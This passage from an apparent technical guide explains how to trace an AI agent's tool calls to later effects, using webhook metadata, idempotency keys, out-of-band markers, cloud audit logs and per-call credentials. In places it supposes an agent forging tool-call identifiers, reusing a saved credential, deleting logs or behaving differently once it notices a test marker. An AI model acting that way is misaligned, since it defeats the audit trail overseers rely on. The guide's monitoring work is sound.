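Following stored data in this way can link an effect to far too many earlier steps. Security researchers had this problem, which they call dependency explosion, when tracing attacks through operating system records of the files and network connections that each process read or wrote. If a process runs for hours, each output could depend on any of the inputs before it. An investigator who assumes it depends on all of them gets a graph that includes almost everything.

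*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* describes a staged attack in which a user kept an email program and a browser open for 29 minutes, received 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. Tracing back from that program through the standard Linux audit log produced a graph with 354 edges. The browser alone had 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. Timing didn't identify the source, because the browser passes file writes to a separate thread, and the last connection before the write was to Google.

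Their remedy, BEEP, splits a process into units. Most long-running programs have a loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again, and BEEP treats each pass as one unit. It also logs where one unit leaves work in memory for another. This reduced the graph to 23 edges, which still included the right email and website. For 100 randomly chosen files from a day of one person's computer use, the average graph shrank from 786 edges to 67. All 94 long-running programs that the researchers examined had such a loop, and the extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4 per cent.

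BEEP reduced the graph even more when tracing forwards. In another staged attack, an intruder edited the command shell's history file. Every new shell reads that file, so the ordinary graph linked 348 processes and 512 files to the attack, while BEEP's graph contained four processes and one file. A settings file that every service loads, or a memory file that every agent run loads, can inflate a graph in the same way.

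BEEP has to discover the loops from training runs. *MPI* avoids this by marking an application's own tasks in its code, and *HADES* (2024) divides activity by logon session, which also helps across machines. Smaller graphs are still needed. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that graphs can exceed a million edges, while managers who work with security products, when surveyed, put the desirable size at around 10 to 100.

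For the worker and the nightly job, one span per order does the same. This works less well for the agent. Its harness also runs a loop, with one pass per step, but the model receives the earlier conversation again at every step, so step 7 could depend on anything in steps 1 to 6 and on any note the harness loaded. Dividing the harness's activity by run removes false links between customers, but within a run the log shows only what the model received. Finding out which inputs mattered takes about one rerun per candidate input, and more if the model's responses vary between runs.

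## Getting an identifier back from outside services and webhooks

Suppose nobody changed the card this time, so the row for order 4127 still contains `call_7a`. At 23:00 the nightly job reads the row and sends a refund request to the payment provider. The job's tracing library may add a `traceparent` header, but the provider can ignore it. The webhook that arrives at 10:00 on Tuesday is a new request from the provider, so the shop's server starts a new trace for it.

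To connect the two, the shop needs a value that the provider stores with the refund and sends back. The five candidates differ mainly in who creates them and when.

### What Stripe and GitHub send back

The provider's request identifier is the obvious choice for matching a webhook to the request that caused it. *The Event object*, a documentation page from the payment provider Stripe, describes an event as the record that a webhook delivers. Each event has a field for the identifier of the API request that caused it, which is empty if the event was automatic. The shop learns this identifier from Stripe's response, so if the response is lost, the shop has nothing to match the webhook against. Williams (2017) raised this problem on Stripe's discussion list and asked Stripe to include the idempotency key in webhooks.

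An idempotency key is a unique value that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid doing the work twice. The shop chooses the key, so it can save the key before sending the request. Stripe events from 23 May 2017 onwards contain the key if the request had one (*The request field of the Events object now specifies both the request*, 2017). Some providers may not do this. Adyen, another payment company, returns the key in a response header, which confirms a retry but doesn't help if the response never arrives.

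A metadata field lets an API's user store their own values. Stripe's *Metadata* allows 50 key-value pairs per object, with up to 500 characters in each value, and a webhook that contains the object normally contains its metadata. In its example, a shop attaches a cart number to a checkout session and a buyer later pays. The resulting event contains the cart number but no request identifier or idempotency key. Shippo, which sells shipping labels through an API, also returns a user's metadata in its webhooks.

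The identifier of the created object, here the refund, appears in the response and in later events about that refund. The delivery identifier is the weakest candidate because the provider creates it only when there is something to report. It helps the receiver recognise duplicate deliveries but can't be used to trace an event back to the step that caused it.

| Value | Created by | Known if the response is lost? | In a Stripe event? | In a GitHub webhook? |
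|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Provider, on receipt | No | Yes, unless automatic | Not in the headers |
| Idempotency key | Shop, before sending | Yes | Yes, unless automatic | Not in the headers |
| Metadata | Shop, before sending | Yes | Yes, in one of two formats | In some types of event |
| Object identifier | Provider, on creation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery or event identifier | Provider, afterwards | Doesn't apply | Yes | Yes |

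The GitHub column comes from the code-hosting service's *Webhook events and payloads*. `repository_dispatch` is one type of event that returns the caller's own values. A program asks GitHub to raise this custom event, and the resulting webhook contains whatever the program put in the `client_payload` field of its request.

Stripe's *How events work* distinguishes snapshot events, which contain the whole object, from thin events, which contain only identifiers and a few details such as the time. Stripe recommends thin events for new integrations. A shop that uses them has to fetch the refund to read its metadata, and the fetch returns the refund's current state, which may have changed since the event.

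### A lookup table for the refund

The nightly job should write a row to a lookup table before it contacts the provider, then send both of its own values:

```
POST /v1/refunds
Idempotency-Key: 6e0b41c7

payment_intent=pi_20
metadata[tool_call_id]=call_7a
metadata[order]=4127
```

The row fills up in two stages:

| Column | Value | When the job writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `call_7a` | Before the request |
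| Order | 4127 | Before the request |
| Job's `traceparent` | (the job's span for this order) | Before the request |
| Idempotency key | `6e0b41c7` | Before the request |
| Request identifier | `req_301` | After the response |
| Refund identifier | `re_55` | After the response |

Suppose that Tuesday's webhook reports the bank's reference number for the refund, which can take up to seven business days according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. In shortened form, with invented identifiers, it might look like this:

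```json
{
  "id": "evt_701",
  "type": "refund.updated",
  "data": {
    "object": {
      "id": "re_55",
      "metadata": { "tool_call_id": "call_7a", "order": "4127" }
    }
  },
  "request": { "id": null, "idempotency_key": null }
}
```

Both request fields are empty because no request from the shop caused this event. Someone who had saved only the idempotency key could match Monday night's `refund.created` event but not this one.

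The program that receives the webhook can restore the link in four steps:

1. It checks the webhook's signature, which shows that the provider sent the event and that nobody altered it on the way.
2. It looks up `re_55` in the table.
3. If it finds nothing, it looks up the tool call and order from the metadata and adds the refund identifier to that row. This covers lost responses, as well as webhooks that arrive before the job has saved the response.
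4. It opens a span with a link to the job's span, copies `call_7a` onto it and passes `call_7a` to the program that emails the buyer.

The email can now be traced to step 7, but the signature doesn't guarantee that the metadata is true. If the agent can use the shop's payment credentials, it can put any tool-call identifier in the metadata.

### Lost responses and repeated requests

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends putting a local identifier in the metadata so that a shop can match objects it first learns about through a webhook. For example, a refund may exist even though the request for it returned a 500 error. After an incident, Stripe tries to resolve failed operations and send webhooks for any objects created in the process, but a retry with the same idempotency key still returns the old error. The job's log could therefore show a refund as failed even though the customer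 received it.

Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* guarantees them for only 24 hours, which is an awkward number for a nightly job. If the job repeats Monday's unresolved request at 23:00 on Tuesday, the key may be gone, and the provider may treat the repeat as new. A second full refund would fail because refunds can't add up to more than the original charge. A second partial refund could go through, leaving two refunds that both correctly lead to `call_7a`. (The newer version of the API has a 30-day window.)

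Suppose the agent calls the refund tool again in step 9, and both calls lead to a request to the provider. The provider treats the requests as two operations if the shop generates a separate key for each tool call, but treats the second as a repeat if the shop derives the key from the order number. For a repeat, Stripe compares the parameters and returns an error if they differ, which they presumably would if the metadata contained a new tool-call identifier. If they match, the response has the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. The job should log that header or error as evidence that the second call changed nothing.

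### Events that somebody else caused

A charge can have several refunds, and staff can issue them by hand in Stripe's web Dashboard. An investigator who matches only on the charge may therefore attribute a staff member's refund to the agent. The older `charge.refunded` event makes this mistake easier because it doesn't contain the refund's details. Since the change described in Stripe's *Adds created, updated, and failed events for all refund types* (2024), a shop can listen for `refund.created` instead for any type of refund.

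Matching on the refund itself can still leave the cause of an event unclear. If a staff member cancels `re_55`, the cancellation event contains `call_7a`, because the metadata belongs to the refund. The metadata identifies the call that led to the refund, but finding out who cancelled it requires the provider's audit log. The metadata also doesn't show why a refund went out when it did. If the shop's balance is too low, Stripe holds a card refund as pending until there is enough money, so the payment may go out because somebody topped up the account on Thursday.

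Sometimes the other party is outside the shop. With bank debits, the customer's bank may reverse the original payment while the shop is also refunding it. The customer then gets the money twice, though only the shop's refund came from the agent.

GitHub's webhooks have a `sender` field, but GitHub warns developers in its documentation not to assume that the sender is the person responsible for the event. If GitHub can't identify a user, for example because an internal process triggered the event, it fills in a placeholder account called `ghost`.

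Anyone with suitable credentials can also overwrite or delete a metadata value, so metadata has the same weakness as the identifier column in the orders table. Because 50 pairs are available, a program that modifies a refund can add its own key and leave the original alone. Piano, which manages subscriptions for other companies, tags the Stripe objects it creates and uses the tags to filter out events unrelated to its service. It tells customers not to edit these tags.

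### Duplicate, late and reordered deliveries

Counting webhooks is a bad way to count effects because Stripe may deliver the same event more than once. It keeps trying for up to three days if the shop's server doesn't confirm receipt, and a person can resend an event by hand up to 30 days after it occurred. If the shop's program emails the buyer for every delivery, a resend on Friday produces another email that day. That email traces back to step 7, but its immediate causes are the resend and a program that doesn't check for duplicates.

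The usual check is to save each event identifier and skip any that has already arrived. It misses two cases:

- Stripe sometimes creates two separate events for one change. Its advice is to compare the object identifier and the event type. For `refund.updated` this seems risky, since a refund can have several real updates, so the contents need comparing as well.
- A shop that is switching formats may get both a snapshot and a thin event for the same change. Stripe's *Migrate from snapshot events to thin events* explains that the thin one then contains the other's identifier in a field called `snapshot_event`.

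GitHub gives every webhook delivery an identifier in the `X-GitHub-Delivery` header, and a requested redelivery keeps the original value, according to GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks*. In *Same git json attribute x_github_delivery for different webhook events*, gsm23 reported that the same value can also appear several times without a redelivery. The first reply suggested that several endpoints might be subscribed to the same webhook.

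Events may also arrive out of order. The timestamp on a snapshot event is only accurate to the second, and Stripe advises against using it to sort events. An investigator can instead work out the order from the states the events report. For example, a refund must be created before it can fail, even if the webhook for the failure arrives first.

Some events arrive late. For example, a refund can fail up to 30 days after the shop issues it, when the bank returns the money and the shop has to find another way to pay the customer. Stripe provides full event records for only 30 days, and after that it shows just a summary for up to 13 months, so the shop should save each event when it arrives.

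### Metadata on later objects

Metadata generally stays on the object where the shop put it. For example, Stripe's *How metadata works with related objects* explains that a balance transaction, the accounting entry for a movement of money, doesn't inherit the metadata of the charge behind it. Someone who starts from the entry for order 4127 won't find `call_7a` there. But according to Stripe's *The Refund object*, a refund contains the identifier of its balance transaction, so they can search for the refund that contains this identifier and read its metadata. Shops can also add metadata as a column in financial reports, according to Stripe's *Create custom columns using metadata*. That may be the easiest way for an accountant who notices the refund months later to find it.

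The exceptions can mislead an investigator in the other direction. Suppose an agent creates a monthly subscription for a customer and labels it `call_5d` in its metadata. Stripe copies the subscription's metadata to each invoice. In June a staff member doubles the price. July's invoice still has the agent's label, although the agent didn't set that price.

A single invoice can also contain two conflicting versions of the subscription's metadata. The invoice's own copy is a snapshot from when the invoice was created, while the subscription's line items show its current metadata. If somebody has edited the metadata since, the snapshot is better evidence of what the label was when the invoice was created.

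### Services without a free field

Some services neither accept an arbitrary value from the caller nor return an identifier. Until February 2026, a program that started a workflow (an automated job, such as a deployment) through GitHub's dispatch interface got an empty response. If two programs started the same workflow within a few seconds, it was hard to determine which run belonged to which program. One participant in the discussion *The dispatches API should return the run ID* describes working around this by sending a unique value as an input, having the workflow copy it into the run's name, and then searching recent runs for that name.

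GitHub's *Workflow dispatch API now returns run IDs* (2026) announced that callers can now set `return_run_details` to receive the run's identifier and address. This setting is optional, so an older tool that doesn't set it still gets the empty response.

The workaround is also useful with other services, since most store something the caller chooses, such as a file name, branch name or invoice reference, and a short identifier often fits there. GitHub's coding agent, for example, adds a line called `Agent-Logs-Url` to each commit message, with a permanent link to the session's logs (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). GitHub also signs these commits and lists the person who started the task as co-author. The link identifies only the session, so an investigator still has to find the step in its logs.

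If a service has no such field at all, the investigator has to fall back on times and contents.

### The CloudEvents tracing extension

CloudEvents is a common format for describing events so that programs from different makers can exchange them. Its Distributed Tracing Extension adds a `traceparent` attribute, and optionally `tracestate`, to the event itself. These attributes preserve the context in which a program created the event. They don't replace the usual HTTP headers, which change at every hop. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for CloudEvents Spans* forbids changing the context once it is set. The current version refers developers to the general messaging conventions first and presents the extension as an option for instrumentation that doesn't follow them.

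For the refund, the extension would solve the problem only if the provider saved the trace context from Monday's request and attached it to Tuesday's event. A provider using the extension normally would more likely attach the context of its own internal trace, which the shop can't look up. Neither the sample events in Stripe's documentation nor GitHub's list of webhook headers includes `traceparent`.

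The extension is more useful after the webhook has arrived. The receiving program can find `call_7a` in the lookup table, wrap the event as a CloudEvent with the context of its own span, and pass it on to the email program and the accounting system. If that span has a link to the nightly job, every later consumer can trace the event back to the job.

### Markers and out-of-band testing

All these methods need some cooperation from the service. In a test, another option is to put a unique value, called a marker, into the content of the action and watch for it to reappear. The run name in the GitHub workaround is a simple marker. A web address used nowhere else is a more powerful one, because any contact with it produces a record on the testers' own server.

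Security testers use such addresses to find server behaviour that doesn't show in a response. They call this out-of-band testing, since the evidence arrives through a separate channel. The tester controls a domain and the name server that answers lookups for it, then enters a different address in each field of, say, a web form:

```
name       a81k.probe.example
company    c20x.probe.example
note       m47q.probe.example
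```

The form may respond normally every time. But if a report generator opens the address in the note that night, it first has to look up `m47q.probe.example`, and the tester's name server logs the lookup. The tester then knows that something behind the form opens addresses from the note field, even if it happens a day later on a machine the tester can't see. The lookup often reaches the name server even when a firewall blocks the web request that would follow.

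A harness can do the same for an agent's tool calls. For example, the refund tool might accept a note to the customer. After the model has responded, the harness adds a new web address to the note and saves the address next to `call_7a`. On Tuesday the shop's system copies the note into its email, and at 10:02 something opens the address. The testers can link the email to step 7 even if every other identifier was lost along the way. The payment wouldn't open the address, but the testers could still search its records for it.

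A contact proves less than it may seem to:

- **Copying.** A staff member may paste the note into a chat, where the chat program fetches the address to show a preview. The marker identifies where the text came from but not how it got there.
- **Link scanners.** Many mail systems open the links in incoming messages to check them for malware. A visit two minutes after the email went out may have nothing to do with the buyer. Testers can send a few harmless marked messages to a mailbox that nobody reads, to learn what the scanner's visits look like.
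- **Altered text.** Programs shorten notes, rewrite links and change capital letters to small ones. Domain names ignore case anyway, so the marker should rely only on letters, digits and enough length to be unique. An agent that summarises the note will probably drop the address altogether.
- **An agent that notices.** An odd address may suggest to the model that it is in a test, and it may then act differently, or open the address itself. Adding the marker after the response avoids this for step 7, but a later step may read the note back. An ordinary-looking reference number attracts less attention, at the cost of producing no contact.

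A lack of contact is only weak evidence that the effect didn't happen, because it may have happened without anything opening the address. It helps to send one marked refund along the whole path by hand before the test, to check that the marker can get through.

### Email and decisions by people

An email normally has a `Message-ID` header, and a reply repeats that value in its `In-Reply-To` header. If the shop stores the `Message-ID` of Tuesday's email with `call_7a`, it can match the buyer's reply to the refund. Some mail services replace the identifier when they send the message, so the shop has to store the final one. The shop can also give each email its own reply address, such as `returns+m47q@shop.example`, which identifies the original email even if the buyer writes a new message to that address instead of replying.

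The shop may not have sent every email. Stripe can email customers about refunds directly if the shop has enabled this and the customer's address is on file. The buyer might then get two emails about order 4127, only one of which appears in the shop's mail log.

An effect can also depend on a person acting after the agent's step. For some payment methods, including certain bank transfers, Stripe has no direct way to return the money, so it emails the customer to ask for bank details. The refund stays in the `requires_action` state until the customer answers, and fails if they don't answer before the deadline. The delay could be long, but it doesn't make tracing harder, because the refund keeps the same identifier and metadata throughout.

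The link is also fairly safe when a person approves something in a system that keeps the identifier. If a developer reviews and merges a coding agent's commit and the code goes live, the commit message still contains the address of the session's logs, unless the developer rewrote the message while merging. The review system should record who approved the change, when, and which version they saw, since the agent may have added another commit after the review.

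Getting an identifier back is much harder when a person reads something and then acts elsewhere. Suppose the buyer gets Tuesday's email, phones the shop and asks for the delivery fee back as well. A staff member agrees and refunds it in the Dashboard. Nothing in that second refund refers to `call_7a`, and no tracing library could have added it. But the staff member must choose a reason for the refund, and choosing "Other" requires a note. If the shop has staff open a case for each call and enter the case number in that note, an investigator can trace the refund to the case, and the case to the email the buyer mentioned.

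Without a case number, the best source is probably the staff member, and it is better to ask soon. A clear answer would show only that the email prompted the call. The staff member could have refused, so the agent's step was at most one of several causes of the second refund.

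## Reading third-party audit logs

When a service returns no value that can be traced to the agent, its audit log may still record the effect. The service's operator writes that log, so neither the shop nor an agent that can edit the harness's files can usually alter it. The log can also show what a script did when the harness recorded only a shell command, such as which file the script deleted from cloud storage and with which credentials.

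A third-party audit log normally doesn't record which agent step led to a request, because the service never receives the model response that prompted it. To trace a log entry back to the step that caused it, an investigator has to use what the service does record, which is an actor, a session or credential, and usually a request identifier.

### The fields in three audit logs

The table compares CloudTrail, which logs requests to AWS services, with GitHub's audit log and the logs of Microsoft Entra, which manages accounts and sign-ins for Microsoft's cloud products.

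| | AWS CloudTrail | GitHub | Microsoft Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | `userIdentity` | `actor`, `actor_id` | `initiatedBy`, `performedBy` |
| Session or credential | Role session name, `accessKeyId`, `sourceIdentity` | `hashed_token`, `token_id` | In the separate sign-in logs |
| Request | `requestID` | `request_id` | `correlationId` |
| Are reads recorded? | Reads of settings by default, reads of stored files only if switched on | Git clones and fetches, some API requests if switched on | No, only sign-ins and changes to the directory |
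| Delivery delay | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | No figure in the streaming guide | Varies, so measure it with a test action |
| Retention | 90 days in the event history, or as long as the customer keeps the files | 180 days, but 7 days for Git events | 7 or 30 days, depending on the licence |
| Added for AI agents | A mark on calls made through AWS's own MCP servers | `actor_is_agent`, `agent_session_id` | `agentType`, `blueprintId` |

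Comparing a system's state before and after a run can't reveal reads, because they change nothing. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, CloudTrail by default logs only management events, such as creating a storage bucket, and not data events, such as reading or overwriting a file in it. With that default, an agent could read every file in a bucket without leaving an entry, and turning on data event logging after the test doesn't recover the missing entries.

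GitHub's audit log has different gaps. Its Git events include cloning and fetching, as Splunk notes, so they can show that an agent copied a repository. But an export of Git events omits any that began in a web browser or through the API. GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* gives the example of merging a pull request (a proposed set of changes) in the browser. The merge pushes changes to the main branch, but the export contains no Git event for that push. Customers who stream the log to their own systems can include API requests, but only those to endpoints that GitHub considers relevant to security.

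An empty search result is weak evidence that nothing happened. Before relying on one, an investigator should perform the same kind of action by hand and check that it appears in the log.

### Late entries and short retention

AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes, which AWS doesn't guarantee. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of deliveries in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99 per cent of entries arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Cox found nothing unusual about the events that arrived hours late.

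Log entries arrived faster in busy accounts than in quiet ones. In the busiest region of Tracebit's busiest account, they took an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in the quietest region nearly every entry took five minutes. Cox suggests that the first event starts a five-minute timer, and CloudTrail then delivers everything that arrived in the meantime as one file. This is a guess made without inside knowledge of CloudTrail, but it fits the data. Test accounts are usually quiet, so a scorer that reads the log two minutes after a run may find nothing.

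CloudTrail can also deliver late entries and corrections to earlier ones, so an investigator may need to update a log they have already downloaded. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes an `addendum` field for both. A correction contains the original event identifier, which links it to the entry it corrects.

Log entries can expire before an investigator looks for them. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* gives a retention period of 180 days for most events but only seven days for Git events, so a clone on Monday is gone from the log by Tuesday of the following week. GitHub also displays only the last three months by default, so an investigator who doesn't set a date range may wrongly conclude that an older entry has expired.

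Streaming solves this if someone turned it on before the activity occurred, because the stream doesn't include earlier events. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, the stream may deliver an event more than once, and a customer who pauses it for longer than seven days loses part of the record.

An agent with broad permissions might be able to delete a log once it is in the customer's own storage. Changes to the customer's settings don't affect AWS's event history, but that history contains only management events. To record other events, a company with several AWS accounts can set up a trail (a standing instruction to deliver log files) for the whole organisation. Member accounts can't modify or delete that trail and by default can't open its files, so it is safer to run the agent in a member account. AWS also offers a way to check whether anyone has changed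 the files since delivery.

### Fields that mark AI agents

Of the three companies, only GitHub has a log field for an agent's session. *Audit log events for agents* lists `actor_is_agent`, which is always true for these entries; `user`, the person who started the work; and `agent_session_id`, for events that came from a session. An investigator can find the entries by filtering for Copilot, GitHub's own agent. If the shop's agent uses an ordinary access token instead, its actions presumably appear under the token owner's name, with nothing to show that an agent took them.

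Some enterprises can trace an effect closer to the step that caused it by exporting the agent's prompts, responses and tool calls. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced this export. Each exported record contains the body of one request or response, cut short if necessary to fit a 1 MB limit. The documented fields don't include `agent_session_id`, so investigators may have to match a session in the audit log to its exported tool calls by user and time, unless the body contains the session identifier or both records share a request identifier.

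In Entra, one agent can appear as three kinds of actor. Microsoft logs the agent's blueprint (the template for a type of agent) under application events, the agent's own identity under service principal events (which cover accounts for programs), and its user account under user events. Someone who searches only user events will miss whatever the agent did under its own identity. An agent can use its own permissions or a user's, so its sign-ins may be spread over all four of Microsoft's sign-in logs. The `agentType` property helps to gather the audit entries, but it doesn't distinguish one run from another.

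AWS logs can show that a call came through an MCP server that AWS hosts, but not which agent made it. For these calls, CloudTrail records a value such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` in the fields `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`. AWS classes them as data events, so they too are missing from the logs by default. If a coding agent instead runs an AWS command in its shell, the call bypasses the MCP server, and the log entry looks exactly like one from the developer whose credentials the agent used.

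The hosted MCP server also has its own, unusually detailed log entries. AWS records the tool, the message's `id`, a session identifier and an exact copy of the request's parameters. The copy is needed because one of the tools, `call_aws`, can run any AWS API operation, so its name alone doesn't identify the operation. If the copy includes the `_meta` field, it would also contain the harness's `traceparent`, which includes the agent's trace identifier. One test call is enough to check this. The session identifier may be less dependable, because AWS's sample entry uses a 2024 version of MCP and the July 2026 revision removed the protocol's session header.

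### From a shared account to a credential per tool call

The actor field can't be more specific than the credential that the agent used.

| Credential | What the log identifies | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| One service account for all the shop's software | The shop | The program, the run and the step |
| One account per agent | The agent | The run and the step |
| One short-lived credential per run | The run | The step |
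| One short-lived credential per tool call | The tool call, and so the step | Which request, if the call made several |

Many agents fall short of the second row because developers often let coding agents use their credentials, sometimes with administrator rights, as AWS warns. The log then identifies the developer, who may not have taken the action.

The shop can use the last row if it runs its own harness or tool server, because it can then request new credentials before each tool call. With an off-the-shelf coding agent, it can usually only choose the credentials in advance, but a script that starts each run with new ones would still let it use the third row.

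In AWS, the session name can show which agent run an entry in the log came from. A program starts a session, and names it, when it assumes a role, which is a set of permissions it can use for a limited time. The sample code in AWS's guidance for agents uses fixed names such as `agent-data-reader` and `mcp-server-session`, so all runs look alike in the log. Replacing the fixed name with the run's identifier takes a one-line change.

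GitHub has no session name, but its audit log contains a hash of the token used for each request. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* recommends searching for that hash when a token has leaked. The same search finds an agent run's entries if each run gets its own token. The harness saves the hash next to `run_0412` instead of the token because the hash is enough for the search and is harmless if stolen.

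A credential usually remains valid after the tool call has ended. AWS's sample code, for example, requests a one-hour credential. If step 7 started a background process that changes a file at 14:50, the log correctly links the change to step 7 through its credential. But if the agent saved the credential to a file in step 7 and used it again in step 12, the log still points to step 7, even though step 12 caused the new entry. Entries with times outside the tool call's span therefore need a closer look.

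A tool can also put a correlation identifier in its user agent, a short text with which a client program describes itself. CloudTrail and GitHub both record this text, and many HTTP libraries let the program set it. For example, the refund tool could use `refund-tool/1.4 call_7a`. Anyone can forge the user agent, so it isn't evidence of identity, and AWS's hosted MCP servers replace it with their own name.

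None of this helps trace the 23:00 payment to the agent step that caused it, because the nightly job uses its own key for every request. Tracing it still requires the metadata and the lookup table.

### A role session named after the run

Suppose that the refund tool also saves a credit note for order 4127 in S3, AWS's file storage. The storage belongs to the finance department, which has a separate AWS account. The harness first assumes a role in the shop's account:

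```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/RefundAgent \
  --role-session-name run_0412 \
  --source-identity run_0412
```

With the credentials from that session, the harness then assumes a second role in the finance account, which AWS calls role chaining:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/CreditNoteWriter \
  --role-session-name call_7a
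```

The harness gives the second set of credentials to the refund tool and to nothing else. CloudTrail now has three entries, shown here with invented keys:

| Entry | Caller | Source identity | Access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `AssumeRole` | The harness's own account | `run_0412` | Issues `KEY1` |
| Second `AssumeRole` | `RefundAgent/run_0412` | `run_0412` | Uses `KEY1`, issues `KEY2` |
| `PutObject` (saves the file) | `CreditNoteWriter/call_7a` | `run_0412` | Uses `KEY2` |

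The last entry, in shortened form, looks like this:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-09T14:00:06Z",
  "eventName": "PutObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::222222222222:assumed-role/CreditNoteWriter/call_7a",
    "accessKeyId": "KEY2",
    "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "run_0412" }
  },
  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "credit-notes", "key": "4127.pdf" },
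  "requestID": "req_s3_88"
}
```

The session name can change when a session assumes another role, but the source identity stays the same. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change the source identity during a session and that it passes on to any further role. AWS refuses requests to set a different one. As an example, the security company Red Canary traces the value `followMe` through two role changes to a final API call.

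The source identity has to stay the same, so it can hold the run ID, and the session name can hold the tool call ID. An agent that obtained the first set of credentials could assume the second role under any session name, such as `call_3c`, but the log entry would still contain `run_0412`.

Without a source identity, the investigator has to trace the access keys backward. `PutObject` used `KEY2`, which the second `AssumeRole` issued to a session called `run_0412`, and earlier calls can be traced the same way. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* says the access key may be missing or empty for security reasons, which would break the chain at that point. The entry also includes the session's start time, which may be enough to find the right `AssumeRole`.

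Because two accounts are involved, AWS logs the second `AssumeRole` in both. The finance department's copy may identify the caller only as another AWS account, so an investigator there should look for the source identity in the request's parameters. The two copies have different event identifiers but the same `sharedEventID`, so anyone who merges the logs and ignores that field will count one action twice.

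Both roles need the `sts:SetSourceIdentity` permission. Without it, assuming the role fails and the agent can't work, so it is better to try the setup in a test environment first. AWS doesn't check whether the source identity is true, so the harness has to set it where the agent can't change it. An administrator can also restrict the first role to source identities that begin with `run_`.

The source identity is lost when the next actor is a service. Suppose saving the credit note starts an AWS Lambda function that updates the accounts. The function runs under its own role, and its log entries contain neither `run_0412` nor `call_7a`. CloudTrail's `inScopeOf` field may identify the function, in which case the investigator can look up what started it. As with the nightly job, the remedy is to store the tool-call identifier with the file.

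### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

Agents often act for a particular person, and an investigator wants to know both. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a user's account, has an extension for this called token exchange, published in 2020. Suppose a staff member, Maria, asks the agent to issue the refund. The harness sends the shop's login server Maria's token and the agent's token, and receives a new one with these contents:

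```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-helper" },
  "jti": "tok_901"
}
```

Each line is a claim, a named value that the login server vouches for. `sub` is the person the request is made for, and `act` is the party acting on that person's behalf. If the agent delegates to a subagent, the next token can have the subagent in `act` with `refund-helper` nested inside it, so readers can follow the chain of delegation. Under the standard, the nested entries are informational only, and a service shouldn't base access decisions on them. The standard permits tokens without `act`, which it calls impersonation. With such a token, the refund service and anyone reading its log would see only Maria's identity.

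The `act` claim identifies the agent but not the step. To identify the step, the harness can request a new token for each tool call and save the token's unique identifier, `jti`, next to `call_7a`. The service must still copy the claims into its audit log. The shop can arrange this for its own refund service, but it cannot control what an outside company logs.

One way around this in AWS is for a program to assume a role by presenting a signed token from an outside login server. One of the token's claims can set the source identity. If the shop's login server puts `run_0412` in that claim, CloudTrail records the value, and the agent can't alter the claim without invalidating the signature.

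Transaction tokens are a related proposal from the OAuth working group of the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. A service at the edge of a company's systems exchanges the incoming token for a short-lived signed one, which every internal service passes along with its requests. The new token contains a transaction identifier, the user and some context about the original request, so it resembles baggage that no program on the way can forge or edit. A separate draft by individual contributors adds the agent and the person or system that started it. Both were still drafts in 2025, so the names of claims could change. Transaction tokens are meant for use inside one trust domain, so one could securely carry a link from the refund tool to the worker, but not on to the payment provider.

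### Joining the log to the agent's record

Suppose an investigator wants to account for everything that `run_0412` did in AWS. The harness recorded the tool calls, and the refund tool saved the request identifier from each response. The run's shell commands used a credential named after the run.

1. Collect the log after the delivery delay. For CloudTrail, a first download after 15 minutes and a second the next day would have caught nearly everything in Cox's data. Anything with short retention, such as GitHub's Git events, comes first.

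2. Remove duplicates and apply corrections. CloudTrail has `eventID` for single entries and `sharedEventID` for copies in different accounts. GitHub's entries have a `_document_id`, which should serve the same purpose.

3. Convert all times to UTC and check what they refer to. CloudTrail records when the service completed a request, by the clock of the machine that handled it, so the time should be close to the end of the tool's request and not its start. GitHub's exported Copilot records count milliseconds since 1970. The order of entries in a CloudTrail file means nothing.

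4. Match by request identifier, which occurs in both records and leads to one tool call. The pairs also show how far the clocks differ. If the log's time is two seconds later than the harness's in every pair, the investigator can subtract two seconds from the remaining entries.

5. Match what is left by credential. These are mostly requests from scripts, whose responses the harness never received, and requests whose response was lost. A credential per tool call still identifies the step. A credential per run leaves every step that could have used it.

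6. Match the rest by object and time. An entry under the shop's shared account shows only that some program changed `4127.pdf` at 14:20. Any step of any run that had access could be responsible, as could a member of staff, and the match may be a coincidence.

The results might look like this for 30 log entries:

| Matched by | Entries | Which step? |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 22 | Known for all 22 |
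| Credential for the run | 6 | Step 4 or step 9, which both ran shell commands |
| Object and time | 1 | Any step after the credit note existed, or another run |
| Nothing | 1 | Unknown |

Timestamps may show whether step 4 or step 9 caused the six requests. If step 4 ended at 13:52 and the requests came at 14:06, while a command from step 9 was running, step 9 is the likelier source. But step 4 could have left a process running, so the investigator should check whether its command started anything in the background. If the harness saved the contents of the two commands, they are better evidence than the times.

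GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists `request_id`, `hashed_token` and `token_id` among the event fields, so the same matching order applies. The request identifier is useful only if the tool can get the same value from GitHub's response, which is worth confirming with one known request.

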